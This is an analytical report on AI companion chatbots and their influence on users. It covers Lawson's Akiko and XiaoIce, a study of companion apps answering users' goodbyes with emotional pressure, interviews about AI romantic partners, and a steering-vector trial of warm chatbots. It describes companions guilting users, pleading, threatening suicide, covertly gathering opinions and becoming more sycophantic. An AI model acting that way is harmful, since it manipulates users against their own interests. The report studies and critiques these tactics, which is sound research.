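Even a clear difference could have had several causes. Rinna reached people when they were hungry, picked a product likely to suit them and gave them a discount, and some of them were presumably fond of Rinna. To find out how much that fondness mattered, researchers would also need to test the same offer, at the same moment, from a chatbot the users had never talked to. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on hidden promotion, but with other chatbots.

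### Lawson's shop assistant

The unnamed shop may well be Lawson, a Japanese convenience store chain. Zhou and colleagues list Lawson among the companies whose accounts ran on XiaoIce's technology, and Lawson did give out coupons for sweets this way. The fullest description is a marketing case study by 西川 and 白井 (2017), in *企業アバターの効果* ("The Effects of a Company Avatar"). Hidehiko Nishikawa is a professor of marketing, but Akiko Shirai was the Lawson manager in charge of the account, so the study is not independent.

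Since 2010, Lawson had used a cartoon character on social media called Akiko, a 20-year-old student who worked evenings in one of its shops. In September 2016 it connected her to Rinna's engine on the messaging app LINE so that customers could talk to her. Lawson chose Rinna partly because it knew that users seldom blocked Rinna's account. People often follow a company's account to get a free gift and then block it, but Akiko was fun to talk to, and some people who had blocked her came back. Talking to Akiko kept customers connected to an account that Lawson could use for advertising.

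Akiko chatted about anything and sometimes showed a coupon for sweets. She also told fortunes that ended with a product recommendation, and played a word game in which all her answers were Lawson products or services, with pictures. Nishikawa and Shirai note that customers learned the product range this way without trying. A personality quiz recorded whether someone preferred sweet or spicy food, for use in later recommendations.

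Other companies could pay to reach Akiko's followers. In May 2017 the drinks maker Suntory wanted to give free bottles of its Iyemon tea to people who had never tried it. Akiko asked users three questions, including whether they had drunk the tea before, and showed a coupon only to those who had not. Lawson could collect nearly 700,000 survey responses in a day through Akiko.

Nishikawa and Shirai do not report how many people used the coupons that the AI version of Akiko gave out. Their only figure for coupon use is from 2013, three years before she could chat, when coupons went to all of her 10 million LINE followers and about 500,000 (5%) had printed one in a shop.

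Lawson also valued what customers told Akiko, and called the chat records "friend data". A chat may reveal why somebody bought a product or never would, which a loyalty card doesn't record. Nishikawa and Shirai point out that Akiko could mention a product by name and draw out the customer's opinion without asking a question. A customer who complained about a new dessert might not have known that this was market research. Collecting opinions covertly isn't the same as changing them, but the information would help anyone who later tried to do so.

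Lawson's customers knew that Akiko was a company character, but Nishikawa and Shirai had the impression that people took her messages as coming from a part-time shop assistant, not from the company. About half of those who replied to her on Twitter wrote about her as they might about a friend, in phrases such as "Akiko said so". When Lawson was in the news, hardly anyone mentioned it to her. These observations come from a manager and predate the chatbot, but they suggest that users can know who the sponsor is and still not see a recommendation as an advertisement.

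### Sixty thousand other accounts

From 2015, Microsoft let other organisations build characters on XiaoIce. Zhou and colleagues count more than 60,000 official accounts, including a customer service bot for the Indonesian online marketplace Tokopedia, chatbots for Pokémon and the Chinese game company NetEase, and virtual versions of real singers. Microsoft planned to let each organisation set its character's personality. In 2021, Barnes listed personas created by brands among the ways AI might gain people's time and trust, though such personas had already existed for years.

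This was probably less important than the number makes it sound. Someone who asks Tokopedia's bot about a late parcel isn't in a relationship with it, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many accounts had users who came back to chat.

An organisation that used the engine could control its chatbot's character quite closely. Rinna was a cheeky schoolgirl who drew on words people had typed into Microsoft's search engine, but Lawson could not let its chatbot, Akiko, be rude to customers. So Microsoft trained several versions, and Lawson's staff spent about four hours a day for two weeks checking them for unsuitable replies. The project took ten months.

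### What Tencent removed in 2017

Barnes wrote in *Risks from AI persuasion* that XiaoIce was modified in 2017 after making remarks critical of the Chinese Communist Party. But journalists reported at the time that the direct criticism of the Party came from another company's chatbot, and that Microsoft was already filtering XiaoIce.

From the beginning, XiaoIce had depended on the goodwill of Tencent, the company behind WeChat and the messaging service QQ. Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing* (2014), whose title uses another spelling of the chatbot's Chinese name, recounts that Tencent blocked it on WeChat within a week of its launch in 2014. It reappeared on the rival network Weibo about a month later.

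By November 2016 XiaoIce was avoiding political subjects. CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reports that it also sidestepped questions about Donald Trump. Asked about the Dalai Lama, it replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" Microsoft confirmed at the time that it filtered a range of topics, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. TechStory (2016), a less reliable source, adds that XiaoIce "blacklisted" users who kept asking.

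The filter evidently didn't catch everything. In early August 2017 Tencent took XiaoIce off QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot from the Beijing firm Turing Robot. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) credits the Financial Times with breaking the story. *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (Reuters, 2017) gives the fullest account of the offending replies. When a user asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, it answered "no". In another exchange, which Reuters could not verify, a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!" and the bot asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long.

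XiaoIce's offence was milder. A screenshot showed it telling users that its dream was to go to America. Liu explains in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that this was awkward because "China Dream" is a slogan of President Xi Jinping's. XiaoIce took many of its replies from things people had written online, so the line may have started as someone's joke.

Nobody has established who decided on the removal. Liu could not tell whether Tencent was censoring itself or obeying an order, and China's internet regulator did not answer Reuters. Tencent said only that outside companies provided the chatbots and that the service would resume after improvements. The authorities were tightening internet controls before a Party congress that autumn, so Tencent may not have needed an order.

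Reuters tried both chatbots on 4 August. BabyQ, on its developer's website, now suggested changing the topic whenever it was asked about the Party. XiaoIce, on WeChat, said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. It answered a question about Taiwan with "What are your dark intentions?" When Reuters asked how many people live in China, XiaoIce gave no number and said China was the nation it most deeply loved.

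Reuters concluded that the chatbots had apparently been re-educated. That seems right for BabyQ but is less certain for XiaoIce, because Reuters tested the WeChat version, while the remark about America had appeared on QQ. XiaoIce had also already been giving evasive answers for more than eight months. The episode did not end XiaoIce's public career. In the same month, the chatbot beat human poets on Chinese national television.

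### Changing the subject and arguing for a view

When XiaoIce claimed to be too young to understand politics, it was avoiding the subject. The user learned nothing about politics, but did learn that the subject was off limits and could look for information elsewhere. A companion that argued for the Party's view would give reasons, answer the user's doubts and perhaps raise the subject again the next evening. That is much closer to the opinionated partner Barnes had in mind. Nobody in 2016 or 2017 reported XiaoIce arguing this way. The closest example was its statement about the nation it loved, which declared loyalty without giving reasons for it.

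The reply about the Dalai Lama is a special case because it uses the user's relationship with XiaoIce. It implies that somebody who liked XiaoIce would not have asked, and gives no reason for avoiding the subject. This is manipulation, even though it serves only to stop a question. It would presumably work best on users who were fond of XiaoIce, and less well on a journalist testing the filter, who had little to lose by asking again.

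Avoiding a topic was also much easier to build than arguing a case. Zhou and colleagues describe replies that editors wrote in advance to keep XiaoIce from saying anything improper, and they reserve XiaoIce's right not to discuss inappropriate topics. A few such replies can cover any number of forbidden questions. To argue a case, the system would have needed a fitting answer to each new objection, which is hard for a program that mostly looks up old replies. Large language models can write such answers. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three of the main Chinese chatbots of this newer type and finds both censorship and propaganda in them. None of the three gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in detention.

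A companion's silence can also influence people, particularly those who don't know anything is missing. A user who gets news mainly from a companion may never think to ask about a protest it hasn't mentioned. Such an omission would be harder to notice than a clumsy change of subject. But the reports about XiaoIce cover only what it wrote, and nobody measured whether its users' political views changed. The reports show that outsiders could restrict what a popular companion talked about, which is only the third of the five steps.

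The ethical guidelines that Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft cited would not have prevented this. Under one of them, a Siri guideline, an artificial being should respect the moral standards "commonly held in its region of operation". In a country where the government decides what people may say in public, a company could censor its chatbot and still follow that guideline.

### From Microsoft to a company of its own

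On 13 July 2020 Microsoft announced that XiaoIce would become a separate company. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, became its chairman and Li Di its chief executive. Both had helped write the two papers about XiaoIce's design, so the people in charge hardly changed at first. The company kept the names XiaoIce in China and Rinna in Japan. A year later, investors led by Hillhouse Capital valued it at more than $1 billion.

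The business changed more than the management did. Microsoft had launched Rinna largely to show off its AI, and could afford to run it without charging users. The new company needed its own revenue, so it began selling companionship directly. In 2021 it introduced a social app called Xiaoice Island and reopened XiaoIce on WeChat. In May 2023 it announced "GPT clones", chatbots that imitated celebrities, other public figures and ordinary people, and it had released more than 300 by June. Virtual partners were a major part of the plan. Users who paid got more complex replies and voice messages.

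It is hard to tell how many people had such a partner. In 2022, after the change of owner and several new products, the company was still citing its July 2018 figure of 660 million users. That figure doesn't separate people with a virtual girlfriend from those who once asked XiaoIce about the weather.

By late 2026 the company had closed X Eva, its main app, and most of the founding team had left, including Li Di, who has gone back to working on large AI models elsewhere. The language models behind newer chatbots had made most of XiaoIce's original technology obsolete.

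### When the owner changes and the character stays

Some users were attached to XiaoIce. *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), an article for Microsoft's own news site, describes love letters, gifts, and a group of fans who invited XiaoIce to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came. These are the most striking cases Microsoft could find, so interviews with users are a better guide to ordinary attachment.

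For people like these, a sale or a new policy changes who is behind the character, but not necessarily anything they can see. A human friend who took a job with a tea company would probably mention it, and would still have her own opinion of the tea. A companion's new owner can keep its name, voice and nickname for the user while changing what it recommends. The new owner may also acquire the old system's profile of the user, and it benefits from the trust the user developed while another company ran the companion.

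Lawson's experience with Akiko suggests that users may not notice. Before the chatbot, employees wrote all her messages, and by 2016 the sixth person was doing the job. Lawson had a manual that set her tone, the length of her messages and which emoji she could use. According to Nishikawa and Shirai, no customer ever noticed a change of writer. But all six worked for the same company and were trying to sound the same, so this doesn't show whether users would notice if a character's opinions changed.

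A new owner can also raise the price. A new user can compare several chatbots, but someone who has spent two years with one would lose their shared history by leaving, so they may pay for voice messages they would not otherwise have wanted. If the company closes the app, users lose the companion even if they are willing to pay.

Such upheavals are bad for attached users, but they also make it harder to influence anyone for long, because an operator has to stay in business to shift somebody's views a little each year. Barnes's argument depends on a companion being around for months or years. XiaoIce was the most successful companion of its time, but in 12 years it was removed from WeChat and QQ, changed owners, and lost its main app and most of the people who had built it.

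## Companion apps that answer a goodbye with emotional pressure

To show how well XiaoIce comforts people, Zhou and colleagues print a conversation with a woman waiting for a late train. She tells XiaoIce that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce answers, "But I am not sleepy yet." She admits that she isn't either, and they go on talking.

She says goodbye or mentions bed several more times. At one point XiaoIce says goodbye too, but she resumes the conversation herself to say she is glad it is there even though it is a bot. When she writes "Seriously, good night", it jokes that it is almost time to say good morning. When she suggests a little later that she should sleep, it asks about something else in that message. It also asks whether she ever feels lonely and whether she still thinks about her first love. She has written more than thirty messages by the time she says she is finished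 for the day, and XiaoIce wishes her good night.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the woman had recently broken up with her boyfriend, and they credit XiaoIce with restoring her confidence. The chat may well have made her feel better, though one of her last remarks is that it is sometimes worse to be a human than a bot. Each time she said goodbye but kept chatting, she also raised the number of conversation-turns per session (CPS), which the team had set out to increase. But one transcript can't show how often companions respond to goodbyes this way, or whether the response makes people stay.

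### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tried to answer both questions. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since users can just close the app. The team searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". They found one in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of chats with two newer companions. In the longest conversations the share passed 50%. Longer conversations contain more words that might match the list, but people who have chatted for an hour may also feel they owe the chatbot a goodbye. Many of an operator's keenest users would therefore signal that they were about to leave.

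In the audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now." The team did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, using a fresh account or conversation each time, and recorded the companion's reply to the farewell. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand into categories they had drawn up after reading them, and they agreed on nearly all.

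By this coding, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, compared with 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and the team included it as a contrast. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 43%, which press reports have repeated, but the counts for the first five apps come to 374 manipulative replies in 1,000, or 37.4%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) also reports "more than 37 percent".

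The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% the companion implied that it would suffer if the user left, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16% it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie it had supposedly taken that day, a tactic De Freitas and colleagues call a fear-of-missing-out hook. In 13% the companion spoke of physically holding the user back, and in 3% it carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two tactics.

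Some of these replies are fairly innocent. The largest category includes remarks like "Leaving already?", which a human host usually says to be polite. The audit may also have provoked some of the demands for an answer. GPT-4o was told to keep the conversation going with follow-up questions, but the script ended it after exactly four exchanges, even if the companion had just asked a question. Some complaints about unanswered questions may therefore have been accurate. If we count only the replies that claimed the companion would suffer or that spoke of restraining the user, the rate for the five apps falls to at most 13%, which is still high for a conversation of five messages.

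### What people do after such a reply

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye and offered three ways to phrase it. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned messages. People could then press a button to end the chat or carry on for up to ten more minutes. The team paid them for any extra minutes but did not tell them so in advance.

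The averages after the goodbye were as follows:

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
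| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies increased all three measures. The paper's headline result, that such replies raise engagement by "up to 14×", refers only to the number of messages and only to the hook. The increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages is a little over 14 times the starting figure. Calculated the same way, the increase was about five times for time spent and six times for the number of words.

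These ratios are large because hardly anyone writes back to a chatbot that has just wished them a peaceful day. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds and three or four messages, while Jessie's plea that it needed the user added 26 seconds and less than one message.

Besides lacking emotional pressure, the neutral reply closes the conversation, while the other five invite an answer. A friendly question such as "Did you enjoy our chat?" might also have kept people a little longer. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from people's habit of answering when spoken to.

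### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The tactics would be hard to object to if people had stayed because they were having fun, so De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's last reply, with three questions each on enjoyment, curiosity, anger and guilt. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect each feeling accounts for. A feeling counts as a mediator if the message changes it and people who report more of it also stay longer or write more.

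Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on all three measures. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but none of the extra time, which fits people sending a quick complaint. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. Guilt didn't either, perhaps because few people feel guilty about leaving a chatbot after only 15 minutes.

A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people compared only the hook and the neutral reply, and measured enjoyment and curiosity again. Enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 with either reply. Curiosity was about 68 after the hook and 51 after the neutral reply. The team assigned the replies at random, so this is solid evidence that the hook raised curiosity. It is less certain that curiosity made people stay, because they rated their feelings after the chat ended. Someone who had just sent ten more messages might conclude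 that they must have been curious.

The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. After the hook, everyone showed curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was. The researchers had inserted that sentence themselves, so GPT-4 presumably had to invent an answer. After the other replies, many people were polite. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to come back after eight. Others were less patient, and one told Jessie that it was going to stop existing.

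Three-quarters of the people in these conversations repeated that they were leaving. Their messages count as engagement, although many were only second attempts to say goodbye.

The follow-up experiment also varied how long people talked to Jessie before the goodbye, and the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. The tactic worked on people who had no relationship with Jessie, so these experiments don't support the idea that a companion's influence comes from a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues allow that much longer or more intimate conversations might strengthen other tactics, particularly appeals to guilt, but a ten-minute difference is too short to test that.

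### What the tactics cost the firm

Some participants in the first experiment complained on Reddit that Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. This prompted De Freitas and colleagues to study how the tactics might hurt a company. They asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app from a fictional firm, Companiona. Each person saw a goodbye and one of the six replies, then said what they thought of the firm.

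On a 100-point scale, people's intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, and 70 after it pleaded with the user not to leave. These last two replies also made people more willing to warn others about the app and to say that the firm deserved to be sued. Pressuring the user to answer had a smaller effect, and "You're leaving already?" had almost none.

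The hook, a promise of one more thing, did no measurable damage, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. It was also the most effective tactic in the first experiment, so a company that tracked only usage and complaints would have good reason to keep it. However, these opinions come from people who read one imaginary exchange, and the hook may become less appealing with repetition.

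### Sixteen romantic relationships

Interviews with people who have spent months with a companion can show what these brief experiments leave out. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25 years old. Ten of the relationships were ongoing, and some had lasted more than a year. Six people used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and the rest used companion apps.

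Each interview took about an hour. Chen and Hiniker then invited participants to look through their chat histories and share screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Thirteen agreed. According to *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a companion paper, one of them shared a complete chat log instead.

Participants told Chen and Hiniker that their companions ended each turn with another question. When one man left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear all about his day that evening. Another time, when he mentioned being tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and rejected her answer when she said yes. Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had just met Jessie, but several of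 Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to look after their companions.

Ending the relationship was even harder. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. In the most extreme case, a woman was dating a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel she didn't know. He told her what not to wear to a party, and when she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself. She is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

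In another case, a woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. Their arguments quickly used up the app's daily free messages, and then she had to pay to continue making up with him.

Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share. This probably favoured memorable stories, so the cases don't show how common such experiences are. Not all the stories were unhappy. One woman felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on a business trip. She later found the restaurant and no longer felt alone, although she knew the business trip was made up.

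### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Designers use the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive patterns" for interfaces that trick or pressure people, such as a countdown timer on a sale that never ends. Chen and Hiniker propose a new category, relationship-based deceptive patterns. These "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Examples from before chatbots include cartoon characters in children's apps that urge the child to do something, and buttons that make people feel they are disappointing someone by clicking "no".

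Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, list seven patterns, drawing on interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI. The patterns are:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- creating false intimacy
- coaxing them to continue
- asking them for care
- validating them excessively
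- making them doubt their own judgement

In one example of coaxing, a user worries about a nine o'clock curfew, and the chatbot replies that a few more minutes won't hurt. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology compiled a different list, of 37 dark patterns in chatbots, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*.

Chen and Hiniker's definition depends on whose interests a behaviour serves, which is often impossible to tell from a transcript, as with XiaoIce's chat about Ashin. The word "deceptive" also doesn't quite fit. A suicide threat is manipulation, but the pressure is open, and the woman who received the threat understood that it was meant to keep her from leaving.

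All of this research is about whether companions influence people to stay in a conversation or a relationship. None of it measured whether companions changed what people believed or bought, though the interviews hint at both. One woman told her companion that she gives up easily, and he said that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. Hiniker and colleagues report that she now sees this weakness as a strength. The restaurant recommendation and the paid-for reconciliations are further hints. But these are people's recollections, and nobody knows what they would have thought or spent without a companion.

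### Where the tactics come from

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether anyone intended the replies they found. A designer may have written the tactic into the model's instructions. A model trained on engagement data may have learned it because users who received such replies sent more messages. Or the model may be imitating the many jealous messages and stories about jealousy that people have written.

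In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) discuss these causes under the heading of "high attachment anxiety". They add that users sometimes choose insecure or controlling characters. Character.AI offers one called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses that still need testing.

Several causes can also work together. XiaoIce could have come to say "But I am not sleepy yet" without anyone at Microsoft thinking of the line. It may have begun as a message between two friends, which XiaoIce's ranking model then scored highly because it was likely to keep the conversation going.

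To find out whether an operator told its model to pressure users, a regulator or a court could demand to see the model's instructions. Identical phrases from unrelated characters on one app would also suggest that a designer wrote them. To test the effect of engagement data, an operator could send the same goodbyes to copies of its model saved before and after training on that data. If the earlier copy already produced pleas to stay, the human-written text it learned from would be the likelier source. Running the same character on several apps would show how much of the behavior depends on the character and how much on the app.

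In the audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them, even though its researchers had published work on training its chatbots for engagement two years earlier. This counts a little against the idea that training for engagement always makes a companion clingy, though Chai's system may have changed since that work was published, and its rivals may train theirs in the same way. Flourish's lack of manipulative replies is less informative, because Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, business model and characters.

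Intent affects how much blame an operator deserves, but an operator can also adopt a tactic it never planned. A company has chosen to use a plea if it leaves the plea in after its own tests show that pleading keeps people online.

An operator that removed the tactics would still have to decide how a companion should say goodbye. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. Knox and colleagues point out that relationships with companions have no natural end, because a companion does not move away or grow old. They mention a version of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet, that grew up, found a partner and left home.

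One suggested reply for an ordinary evening is "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." But *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for AI assistants, classes phrases like "I'm here whenever you need me" as engagement hooks, though it treats users who have asked for a companion separately. "Enjoy your time with friends!" alone would probably meet both standards.

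## A month-long randomised trial of relationship-seeking AI

Participants in the goodbye experiments had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes when it asked them to stay. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

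The team calls the friendly versions of the chatbot relationship-seeking, meaning that each behaved as if it wanted a bond with the user. It joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, shared things about itself and took a personal interest. The other versions were relationship-avoiding, meaning cold and formal. The team assigned each person a version at random, so it can attribute differences between the groups to the chatbot's behaviour. This trial gives the strongest causal evidence of any study on the first two of the five steps, that users become attached to a companion and that attachment raises trust, disclosure or reliance.

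### Steering vectors

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. Writing "be warm" in the chatbot's instructions would have been easier, but it is hard to make a written instruction exactly half as strong, and a user can override it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, each of which alters it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers. If h is the model's own list at that layer and v is the steering vector, the model carries on with

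h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the dose of the vector. At 0, the model behaves as usual. Adding one copy of the vector (λ = +1) makes the model very warm and sociable, and subtracting one (λ = −1) makes it impersonal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

To find v, the team had three language models write thousands of test conversations in which the same message received both a relationship-seeking reply, r_S, and a relationship-avoiding one, r_A. A training algorithm then adjusted v to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over about 16,000 examples:

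−log σ( dβ [ log( π(r_S | h + dv) / π(r_S | h) ) − log( π(r_A | h + dv) / π(r_A | h) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The algorithm sets d to +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, the quantity shrinks if adding v makes the warm reply more likely and the cold reply less likely. When d is −1, it shrinks if subtracting v does the opposite. The same vector can therefore make the model's replies warmer or colder.

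This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the team used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as λ rose and no less coherent. The team also simulated users who told the chatbot to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The steered model's warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models with written instructions changed by about four points.

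As a side effect, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warmer chatbots probably agreed with people more often too. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from flattery rather than from jokes or claims of feeling. A regulator deciding what to restrict would need to know which of these caused it.

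### Four weeks of conversations

The team recruited 2,028 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them to the UK population on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the month. Dropout did not depend on which chatbot people had. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

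Besides the dose, the trial randomised the subject of conversation and whether the chatbot had a memory. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, choosing from 25 topics about health, careers and relationships. The other half discussed UK policy proposals, which the AI argued for. Half of all participants had a chatbot that used summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the others it started afresh each day.

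Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Participants rated the AI after each one and answered questions about their attachment to it every Friday. Almost all the ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The team did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and those who sign up for a month of daily tasks may differ from those who sign up for one session. Comparisons between the studies are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

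The main results compare the two warm doses, taken together, with the two cold ones. Few companies sell a chatbot as cold as the version at −1, so these figures probably overstate what an operator would gain by making an ordinary assistant friendlier.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but not always. Someone may keep opening a social media app long after it has stopped being fun, and people with severe addictions pursue a drug or a bet they barely enjoy.

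Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI. After the first conversation, the warm chatbots led by 11 points on engagingness. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from people getting used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

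The main measure of wanting was separation distress, based on how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". It averaged 6.04 points higher with the warm chatbots. It also rose in every group during the month, by an average of 1.92 points a week, plus an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, the dose. The average dose was +0.75 in the warm groups and −0.75 in the cold ones, so the gap between them widened by roughly 0.9 points a week. This change was small and only just statistically significant.

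Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. It may have been closer to sadness at the end of a holiday than to a growing craving. People were also about to lose some easy paid work, but that would not explain why those with warm chatbots were sadder than the rest.

Friendships between people also become less exciting as the bond grows, and this is not usually a concern. Kirk and colleagues argue that their participants' relationships with the AI were different because participants felt less understood over time. Perceived understanding was on average 10.34 points higher with warm chatbots, but it fell by 1.70 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster at higher doses.

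The team also wanted a measure of attachment that did not rely on self-report. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and gave them the choice to leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Participants earned a fixed wage, so those who stayed were not paid for the extra time. Still, 44% stayed, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left.

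The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which suggests that people were not only being polite. But warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have regretted it, as 15.8% of them felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

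### Reliance and self-disclosure

An operator who wanted to influence users would care less about their sadness on Fridays than about whether they confided in the AI and acted on its advice. Warmth increased both reliance and self-disclosure, but not by much. The topic of conversation had a larger effect:

| Difference in points | Warm instead of cold chatbot | Emotional instead of political topics |
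|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

The reliance score combined two questions: whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who has discussed a difficult boss can try the advice the next morning, whereas a debate about rail fares gives them little to act on. Part of the 8.61-point difference therefore probably comes from the subject matter rather than a closer bond. Subject matter explains less well why the difference grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. The difference in self-disclosure more than doubled over the same period, from 4.15 points to 9.26.

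Self-disclosure here means how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts, not what they shared. It averaged 68.2 across all groups, well above the other measures of attachment. People were evidently fairly comfortable confiding even in a chatbot that made no effort to be friendly, so an operator who only wanted personal information might be able to get it without users becoming attached.

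These results don't quite prove that attachment itself raises reliance or disclosure, because the team randomised the chatbot's behaviour rather than people's attachment to it. Warm behaviour raised both attachment and reliance, but it could have raised reliance in another way, such as by agreeing with people more. The team didn't ask about trust in the weekly questions. The closest rating, helpfulness, was almost the same for warm and cold chatbots (a difference of 0.22 points), so warmth doesn't seem to have made people think more highly of what the AI told them.

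### The dose with the largest effects

The steering vector let Kirk and colleagues measure how the effects of warmth changed as they increased it, much as drug researchers plot a dose-response curve. The effects were largest at a moderate dose of +0.5, where the chatbot was the most engaging, seemed most like a friend, and left people most attached to it and most interested in AI companionship. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it than at +0.5.

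The team compares this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that talks about experiences it can't have had may cause similar discomfort. It may also just be tiresome, like a new neighbour who tries to become close friends too quickly. Because the trial tested only five doses, the real peak could be some way above or below +0.5.

Attachment and engagement peaked at the same dose, so a company could produce strong attachment without trying to. It would only need to test several levels of warmth, as Microsoft tested changes to XiaoIce, and keep the one that users found most engaging.

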